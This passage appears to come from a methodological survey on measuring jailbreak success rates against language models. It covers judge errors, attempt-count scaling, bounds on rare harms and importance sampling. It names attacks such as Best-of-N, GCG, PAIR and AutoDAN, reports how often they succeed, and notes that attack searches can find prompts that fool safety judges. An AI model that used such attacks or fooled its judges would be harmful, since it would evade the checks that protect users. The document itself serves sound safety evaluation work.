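Schwinn and colleagues corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real successes. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, from first place to last. Multiplying is right when each request has one flagged response, but when a request has ten, only one has to be real for the attack to have succeeded. With a precision of 22% and independent mistakes, at least one of the ten would be real 92% of the time. This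 supports the paper's advice to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) took account of requests with several flagged responses and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. Two people checked 400 flagged responses and found that the judge's precision was 59% for single greedy responses and 54% for requests where only one of many responses had been flagged. After correction, the at-least-once rate of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 attempts fell only from 65% to 62%, while the one-attempt rate fell from 32% to 25%. The one-attempt correction looks too small, since multiplying 32% by 0.59 gives 19%. The 50-attempt correction may also be too small, because it depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. If the judge misreads every response to a request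 in the same way, extra flagged responses add no evidence that the attack succeeded.

False positives don't always inflate ASR@k more than a one-attempt rate. They distort ASR@k most when real successes are rare and most successful requests have a single hit. Precision depends on the true success rate as well as the judge, so a precision of 22% or 59% from one test shouldn't be used to correct the results of another.

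### Requiring several harmful verdicts

Monteuuis and colleagues tried to remove the judge's mistakes by having it judge each response repeatedly. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. For PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the judge's randomness must have caused it.

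The paper calls the drop a correction of an "upward bias" in single verdicts, but the drop doesn't show that single verdicts are biased upward. Suppose the judge flags a particular response as harmful with probability v. It does so ten times in a row with probability v¹⁰, which is lower whether or not the response is harmful. A harmful response that the judge recognizes 95% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 60% of the time. Requiring all ten removes some false positives, but it also discards real successes and measures something closer to the all-of-k rate than to an ordinary ASR. A majority of five verdicts would reduce the random noise with much less of this effect.

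The flat line at temperature zero isn't evidence of accuracy either, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Asking several different judges may not help much more. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges nearly always agreed with each other and disagreed with the human labels.

Some of the paper's numbers are also doubtful. The discussion of random seeds mentions a set of only ten prompts, where one changed outcome moves the ASR by ten points, while the appendix computes confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. According to the introduction, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. According to the results section, it "collapses" the ASR, with a 54-point fall from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. The second version makes more sense, because a more random judge is less likely to return ten identical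 verdicts. Judge temperature probably does matter, but the exact size of its effect needs a larger test.

### Errors that differ between models and attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge makes two equally vulnerable models look different. Both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%, so the observed success rate is 46%. On the second, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about the same for both models.

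They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models. The attack used can also change how often a judge mistakes safe answers for harmful ones. For example, attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may produce garbled answers that a judge misclassifies as compliance. If the FPR differs enough between two attacks, the weaker one can have the higher observed success rate.

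Testers need to justify reusing one set of human labels for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this assumes the judge's true and false positive rates are the same for every model, which testers can check only by labeling some responses from each.

### Checking the judge by hand

The labels should come from a random sample of the test's own responses, including ones the judge didn't flag. Checking only flagged responses measures the judge's precision but not how many successes it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, found that its judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When a judge misses that many, an observed rate of zero is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

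When hits are rare, a purely random sample wastes most of its labels, and it makes more sense to check every hit and a random sample of the rest. The true rate is then

α = q × (share of flagged responses that are real) + (1 − q) × (share of unflagged responses that are real).

In the example with 100,000 responses, people would check all 1,089 flagged responses and find the 90 real successes, so the true rate is at least 0.09%. If they also labeled 1,000 random unflagged responses and found no successes, up to 0.3% of the unflagged responses could still be successes, at 95% confidence. Those almost 300 missed successes would raise the true rate to as much as 0.39%. Checking the flagged responses removes the false positives, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how many successes the judge missed.

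To calculate the FPR, testers have to weight each label by the number of responses it represents instead of pooling the two samples. If they label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses from this example, they will find about 92 false positives among 192 harmless responses. Pooling would give an FPR of 48%, when the true figure is 1%.

For ASR@k, the simplest approach is to check the flagged responses to each request until one is confirmed as a real success. With 100 attempts per request and an FPR of 1%, this takes about one check for each request that never succeeds. It removes false positives without a formula, but it still misses requests if the judge missed all of their successes.

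Each model and each attack needs its own labels. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends recording whether the labelers knew which attack or model had produced a response, and how they settled disagreements. If an attack uses a judge's scores to search for prompts, a different judge should give the final verdicts, since the search may have found prompts that fool the first one.

Human labelers make mistakes too. When Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their hired labelers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels. If a labeler wrongly confirmed 5% of the 999 false hits in the example, that would add 50 spurious successes to the 90 real ones. With hits this rare, a second person should check every hit the first confirms.

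When the judge's error rates come from a small sample, it is safer to report the corrected rate alongside the raw rate than to replace the raw rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. It reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a check on how much the judge's errors could change that result.

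## Bounding and estimating rare harmful outputs

If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and the judge flags none of them, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The result still puts an upper limit on the true rate. For a serious harm, however, even one success in 10,000 could matter, and estimating a rate that low takes either a huge number of attempts or a more efficient way of sampling.

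### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound, calculated earlier for five clean attempts, is the p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, the rule of three, in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is accurate even for small samples. With 20 clean attempts, it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

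*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on p | Harmful outputs this allows in a million such attempts |
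|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so ruling out 0.1% takes 4,603 clean attempts.

A single success in 1,000 attempts raises the 95% upper bound on the success rate from 0.3% to 0.47%. A tester who wants to rule out a success rate of 1% or more while allowing one success needs 473 attempts instead of 299, but must choose the plan before testing. If the tester starts with 299 attempts and continues to 473 only after a success, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

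The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 people (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in 167 people. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate, though nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse.

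A Bayesian analysis gives an average as well as a limit, but after zero successes both depend heavily on the prior. With the uniform prior used earlier, 1,000 clean attempts give an average p of 0.10%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when assuming very little, gives 0.05%. When Winkler and colleagues based the prior on the old agent's record, the 95% limit for the new one fell from 1.8% to 0.11%. A developer with good data on earlier versions of a model could do the same, but would be assuming that the new version resembles them.

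Using an upper bound as an input to another calculation can give a misleading result. Suppose a judge flags none of 300 responses that people have checked and found harmless. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. If the judge then flags 1% of the responses in the real test, putting that upper bound into the correction formula from the previous section gives an estimated true success rate of zero. The bound is a cautious assumption about the judge, but using it this way could hide real jailbreaks. Winkler and colleagues describe the same problem with a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the upper bound for the test's false positive rate cut the estimated chance that she had the disorder from 5.3% to 1.8%.

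### What the bound assumes

When many prompts drawn at random from a pool produce no harmful outputs, the results bound only the pool's average p. A pool with a low average can still contain dangerous prompts, since 1,000 clean results are compatible with 0.3% of its prompts succeeding every time.

The bound applies only to the pool that was sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that harm could be concentrated in requests that are rare in the test but common among users. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test sets therefore don't resemble ordinary use, but Kaur acknowledges that they may still resemble what attackers send.

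**Independence.** Here too, reruns can provide much less information than new prompts. If ten runs of each of 100 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the pool's average rate can be as high as 3%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

The rule of three bounds the rate at which the judge flags responses. If the judge catches only half of real successes, 1,000 attempts with no flags put the upper bound on the true success rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. False positives make the model look less safe than it is. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 2,995 harmless responses.

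### When a clean sheet is good evidence

A model that gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time has a 73.1% chance of giving none on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, because 0.999³¹³ = 0.731. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, it is 59.4%. If the true rate is 1%, the probability falls to 4.3% on StrongREJECT and 0.5% on AdvBench. The probability that a model with no harmful responses on the test has a true rate of 0.1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible that rate was before the test.

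To measure how far a result should shift someone's beliefs, Kaur compares two hypotheses: an elevated harm rate, p, and an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For n independent prompts, the ratios are

no harmful outputs: [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

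one harmful output: 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table applies these formulas to 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | Shift in the odds after no harmful outputs | Shift in the odds after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times, towards the lower rate | 6.8 times, towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times, towards the lower rate | 1.2 times, towards the higher rate |
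| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times, towards the lower rate | 1.5 times, towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times, towards the lower rate | 1.9 times, towards the higher rate |

Finding no harmful outputs provides almost no evidence when harm is rare, because both hypotheses make that result likely, but it is informative when harm is common enough to make the result surprising. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, finding no harmful outputs is the stronger evidence.

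This is weaker support for the value of runs with no harmful outputs than it seems. In the top row, zero and one harmful outputs both favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five in 520 attempts. The elevated rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for one harmful output to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than none. Kaur mentions in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that the evidence from one harmful output can change direction.

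The comparison also concerns only how often harm occurs. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, but no number of harmless responses can rule it out.

Shifting the odds by a factor of ten from an elevated rate toward half that rate takes 458 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. These numbers are higher than the rule of three gives because a rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. For example, 299 clean prompts shift the odds between 1% and zero by a factor of 20, but between 1% and 0.5% by only 4.5.

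Kaur also argues that finding no harmful outputs in any realistic number of tests can't certify safety against very rare harms. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, finding none can't even double the odds in favor of the lower rate if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. The limit of 100,000 is Kaur's assumption, and allowing more prompts would lower the threshold proportionally. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million responses per model, although from only 313 requests.

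A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones takes less effort than a longer test. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same shift from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 in a row without a harmful output, if unsafe models produce one on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur invented these percentages for illustration. To measure the 90% figure, a tester would need models already known to be unsafe.

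### Estimating a rare probability by importance sampling

Estimating p from N direct attempts gives a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(pN)). If p is 10⁻⁴, reducing this error to 10% takes about a million attempts, of which only about 100 will produce harmful outputs.

Importance sampling draws responses from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harm is common, and then corrects for the change:

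1. Draw N responses from the proposal.
2. Have the judge decide which ones are harmful.
3. Give each harmful response x the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the target model would write exactly that response and Q(x) is the probability that the proposal would.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful responses and divide by N.

A response that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal turns up 1,000 times too often, so it counts for a thousandth each time. On average, the estimate equals p, because

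Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = p,

where the sums run over all harmful responses.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁴, the proposal is harmful 10% of the time, and every harmful response has the same weight, 0.001. The relative error is then √(0.9/(0.1N)), which is 10% at N = 900. About 90 of the 900 responses will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 90 × 0.001/900 = 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would need about a million attempts to reach the same relative error.

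In practice, importance weights vary between responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small per-token differences between the target and the proposal compound. If the target assigns each token in a 200-token response a probability 5% lower than the proposal does, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035.

The worst errors come from harmful responses that the target sometimes gives but the proposal hardly ever does, because these responses have huge weights. Suppose the target has two harmful responses, A with a probability of 0.00008 and B with 0.00002. The proposal gives A 10% of the time and B only once in 100,000 draws, so A has a weight of 0.0008 and B a weight of 2. In 900 draws, B has a 99% chance of not appearing. Without B, the estimate will be about 0.00008, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.000064 to 0.000096, which excludes the true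 value of 0.0001. If B appears once, its weight makes the estimate about 23 times the true value.

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted hits that would be as informative. With 90 hits on A it is 90, and adding one hit on B lowers it to about 1. But it drops only after B is drawn, so if the proposal can never produce B, the estimate stays 20% too low without any warning, however many draws the tester makes.

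When none of the proposal's draws is harmful, the rule of three doesn't bound p, because a harmful response missing from the draws could have any weight. A partial remedy is to draw a random tenth of the responses from the unaltered target and use the probabilities of the combined distribution as Q. No weight can then exceed ten, so N draws with no harmful responses give an upper bound on p of 30/N. This is ten times looser than the bound from N direct attempts, so importance sampling isn't useful for showing that a harm is absent, though it is useful for measuring a rare one.

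Reweighting doesn't remove the judge's mistakes. In the example, a typical harmless response has a weight of about 1.1, so a single false positive among 900 draws would make the estimate roughly 13 times too high. But checking 90 hits by hand is much easier than searching a million responses for harmful ones the judge missed.

### Results on language models

Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each target model as the proposal and blended in the target's own token probabilities to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. They compared 1,000 draws per request with 10,000 direct attempts on the same five open models and 313 requests as before. The two methods' estimates agreed on most requests. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling also helped measure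 how often two models made up facts or flattered the user, especially when the behavior was rare.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. If p is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct attempts produce one harmful answer on average, so the direct estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answers in the direct attempts, which would remove 37% of requests with that p and make the direct estimates for the rest too high on average. Some of their estimates are far too small to check this way, such as their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer to one request.

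*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of a proposal. The method starts many responses and pauses them at set points. It then groups similar partial responses, copies some from groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the harmful responses' final weights. It is unbiased however the method forms the groups, but good grouping makes it more precise.

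On three StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs averaged, Liu and colleagues found errors of 14% to 26% for their method and 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. This is a weak test of both methods. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that averaging five direct-sampling runs of the same size would give relative standard errors of about 7% to 28%. On two of the three requests, the altered model that Liu and colleagues used as the proposal produced harmful outputs less often than the target model, so it can't have been a good proposal.

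They also estimated the probability of a rarer event, a very small model writing a toxic story, which is about 10⁻⁵. One of the best versions of their method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Their estimates, averaged over 40 runs, were within 5% of the reference value, but that value came from only 13 toxic stories in a million direct samples, so it was uncertain by about 28%.

Liu and colleagues' most useful result is about broadening the definition of harm after the test. They lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the estimate from the method of Angell and colleagues was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Liu and colleagues' own estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A tester who switches to a judge that counts more outputs as harmful after importance sampling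 should therefore choose a new proposal and draw new samples.

All these methods keep the prompt fixed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs, which estimates how often a random prompt leads to a given output.

### Bounds that are guaranteed

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on p that can't be too high, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low and a 95% bound can be wrong in up to 5% of tests. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. A search program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, which it chooses partly by using the model's internal state. Whenever the text so far counts as harmful, the program adds the exact probability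 of generating that text to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch.

The branches don't overlap, and unexplored ones can only add to p, so the total found so far never exceeds the true value. If the program searches in the wrong places, the bound is lower but still valid. The argument requires a judge that counts harmful text as harmful whatever follows it. In most of the experiments, the judge counted any response containing one of three listed terms as harmful, even if the response was a warning.

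The program generated 1,000 tokens from Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 for a request about making an explosive, and produced a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful responses and gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2%. The search proved that the model could produce a response containing a listed term, which direct sampling had not shown, but p could still be anywhere from less than one in a million to about one in 20. For another request, sent to Phi-4, the lower bound was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each experiment covered several temperatures and took Nazeri and colleagues about an hour on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip.

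Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) object in *BEAVER* that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their program, BEAVER, computes an upper bound too. It explores the most probable branches first and tracks how much of the total probability it has confirmed as harmless or harmful. If it has confirmed 60% as harmless and 5% as harmful, p must be between 5% and 40%.

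BEAVER was tested on five open models for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. It took about two minutes per prompt on the last two tasks, with responses of at most 32 tokens. For toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds were 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B, and 76% and 98% for Llama-3.3-70B. These bounds are far too loose for rare harms. To prove that p is below 0.1%, BEAVER would have to find harmless responses whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9%, which quickly becomes impossible as responses get longer. If the most likely next token always had a 90% chance, the most likely 32-token response would have a probability of 3%, and the most likely 200-token response less than one in a billion.

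With the same computing budget, BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many prompts with a provable chance of more than 10% of a bad response as a sampling program did. But Wadhwa and colleagues required proof from the sampling program too, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the responses it had seen. An ordinary confidence interval takes much less computation. If a prompt has a 76% chance of a toxic response, ten runs will almost always produce at least four, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance exceeds 10%.

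Both guarantees hold only for the tested prompt, sampling settings and maximum length, and only if the judge is right.

### Which methods outside testers can use

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Responses only |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate | Token probabilities and model weights |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Estimate | Ability to continue partial responses; internal states for the best version |
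| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Guaranteed lower bound | Token probabilities and internal states |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Guaranteed lower and upper bounds | Token probabilities |

Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on open models. An outside tester of a commercial model can usually only send prompts and read responses. Even if the service reports the probabilities of the tokens it generates, the tester can't use importance sampling, which requires the target model's probabilities for text sampled from the proposal.

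Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method might work without access to the model's weights, if testers could supply the start of a response and see the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The method also extends to reasoning models in principle, but it would need the probability of the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, and importance weights tend to become more erratic as the text gets longer.

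Methods that use the weights have a drawback too, because they measure only the model, while people who use a commercial service also face its filters. A developer can include the filters by counting a blocked response as a failed attack. Outsiders' tests include the filters automatically, but outsiders have to rely on direct attempts, and they would need about three million without a harmful output to rule out a p of one in a million for a single prompt.

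## Predicting success at attempt counts that were not tested

A tester who has tried every prompt 100 times may want to know how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1,000 attempts. The unbiased estimator of ASR@k requires n to be at least k, so it can't be used to estimate ASR@1000 from 100 attempts, and making another 900 attempts at every prompt may cost too much. The remaining option is to extrapolate from the first 100.

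The plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, can be computed for any k, but it does badly when k is much larger than n. If a prompt has succeeded 0 times in 100 runs, the estimate is 0 for every k. Yet a prompt with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of failing all 100 runs and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. After one success in 100 runs, the estimated chance of success within 1,000 attempts is 99.996%. The plug-in estimate of ASR@1000 is therefore almost exactly the share of prompts that had succeeded by run 100, as if no other prompts would succeed in the next 900 attempts.

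The success rate at higher attempt counts depends on the prompts with a very low p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. By 1,000 attempts, a prompt with a p of 1% has almost certainly succeeded, while one with a p of 0.001% still has only a 1% chance. The result depends on the prompts in between, which are hard to tell apart with only 100 runs.

A few prompts with a tiny p can make the average success rate rise much more slowly than the rate on a typical prompt. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the Best-of-N attack in 2024, fitted a power law to its success under repeated random changes to the prompt. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in k divides the share of prompts still unbroken, 1 − ASR@k, by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law holds at large k if and only if the density of p near zero is a power of p. This explained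 why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so the model had too few prompts with a tiny p to slow the curve.

### The beta-binomial formula

Feng and colleagues assume that p varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The average p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density grows without bound as p approaches zero.

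A prompt survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the beta density by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the same kind of expression with β + k in place of β, so the average over all prompts has an exact form:

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When k is large, the second ratio is close to k^(−α), which gives the power law

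ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α).

Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average p, which is also the success rate on one attempt, is about 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69, so the formula gives an ASR@100 of 73% (the exact value is 74%) and an ASR@1000 of 89%. Each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, the share of unbroken prompts falls to about 40% of its previous value. If every prompt had a p of 9% instead, 100 attempts would break 99.99% of them.

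The approximation fails when k is small. At k = 1 it gives −69%. Feng and colleagues' correction replaces k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 9.0% instead.

To find α and β, a tester uses the fact that a prompt drawn from this distribution produces c successes in n runs with probability

C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Maximum likelihood chooses the α and β that make the product of these probabilities over all m prompts as large as possible. A prompt with 0/100 then counts as evidence that some prompts have a low p, without forcing any p to be zero. In the example, such a prompt has a 60% chance of succeeding in the next 900 attempts.

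Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues had published the same fit three months earlier in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). They wanted to replace a common method that plots the observed success rates for k = 1 to n on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. All those rates come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, and the rates may not yet follow the power law by k = n. On their data, the extended lines often went above 100%.

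The version that Feng and colleagues prefer starts from the success rate observed at n attempts:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

In the example, 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4 again gives 89%. This anchored formula doesn't need β, and it partly corrects for a distribution that isn't quite beta, because the prediction starts from an observation.

Feng and colleagues compute a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the anchored formula. This interval ignores the sampling error in the observed ASR@n. With 159 prompts, an ASR@100 of 74% estimates the rate for similar prompts with a standard error of about 3.5 points. That error alone gives the prediction for 1,000 attempts a standard error of 1.4 points. Resampling whole prompts and refitting α each time would account for the error in both α and ASR@n.

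### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored formula on the 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were text augmentation and ADV-LLM, both described earlier, and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write jailbreak prompts. In each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the plug-in. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its table average 1.66.) These are the results with one of the judges, HarmBench's own classifier:

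| Attack and target model | Actual ASR@1000 | Plug-in | Anchored formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

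The plug-in is accurate only where nearly every request had already been jailbroken by attempt 100, and those easy cases lower both methods' average errors. For text augmentation alone, the mean error across both judges was 2.8 points for the anchored formula and 19.0 for the plug-in.

Calculated from the table, α was about 0.33 for text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini and about 0.15 for ADV-LLM. Success grows faster with k when α is larger, which is why text augmentation overtook ADV-LLM in the comparison described earlier. One sentence in the paper gets the relationship between α and growth backwards. The fitted values apply only to one combination of requests, attack, target model and judge, so changing any of them requires a new fit.

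The formula underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. Its largest error was for text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini with the other judge, where it predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. The 12 results aren't independent, because both judges scored the same attacks, but the pattern suggests the formula makes models look slightly safer than they are.

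A tester can also use the formula to estimate how many attempts would break 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of those is far beyond 200, and longer extrapolations are very sensitive to α. In the example, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts if α is 0.40 and about 11,600 if it is 0.35.

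Adding prompts improves the estimates more than rerunning each prompt more often. In simulations with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 159 prompts, 50 runs per prompt gave estimates of α and β nearly as precise as 1,000 runs. On the real data, cutting the number of requests to 80 raised the mean error from 1.7 points to 2.1, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. But the simulations assume that p follows a beta distribution, and 50 runs per prompt are too few to check that assumption where p is near zero.

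Kazdan and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed number of attempts unevenly among prompts. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and if prompts are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derived an ideal allocation that gives the most attempts to prompts with a p of 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. They tested the fit and the uneven sampling together on mathematics, programming and jailbreak prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts each, and their estimates were closer to the recorded rates than those of older methods. But they couldn't isolate the benefit of uneven sampling on real data. In simulations, it helped most when there were a few very hard prompts among many easy ones.

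### Why 100 attempts can't settle the shape

The distribution of p may not be a beta distribution. This table compares three invented populations of prompts that look alike after one attempt and after 100. In the middle population, 15% of prompts can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, and the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.68 and β = 5.7. In the log-normal population, the natural logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8, and the median p is 2.3%.

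| | Beta (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Beta with 15% unbreakable | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| ASR@10 | 41% | 43% | 34% |
| ASR@100 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| ASR@1000 | 89% | 83% | 96% |
| ASR@10,000 | 96% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Prompts with p below 0.1% | 12% | 18% | 4% |

Adding the unbreakable prompts changes the curve by less than three points up to 100 attempts. The standard error of ASR@10 with 159 prompts is also about three points, so a tester would probably not notice the difference, although it grows to more than ten points by 10,000 attempts. The log-normal population is easier to detect because its curve differs by seven points at ten attempts, but that is still only a little over two standard errors.

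The plain beta formula always predicts that ASR@k will approach 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues extend it to cover unbreakable prompts by multiplying it by 1 − u, where u is the share of prompts that are unbreakable. It is hard to estimate u from 100 runs per prompt, because a prompt with a p of 0.01% will usually score 0/100, just as an unbreakable one does.

### The dispute over the curve

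Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can replace the power law with exponential growth. Their formula for the unbroken share is

1 − ASR@k ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk).

If some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack raises every p above some minimum, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.1%, this happens at around 1,000 attempts, and a tester who stopped at 100 would see little sign of it.

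Halder and colleagues sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly on AdvBench and other prompt sets, with Mistral-7B as the judge. Without an attack, success followed the power law. When they added text found by GCG or by AutoDAN, another automated search for jailbreak text, success against Llama-3.2-3B rose much faster than a power law predicts. An OpenAI model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the power law even under attack, which they attribute to its stronger safety training.

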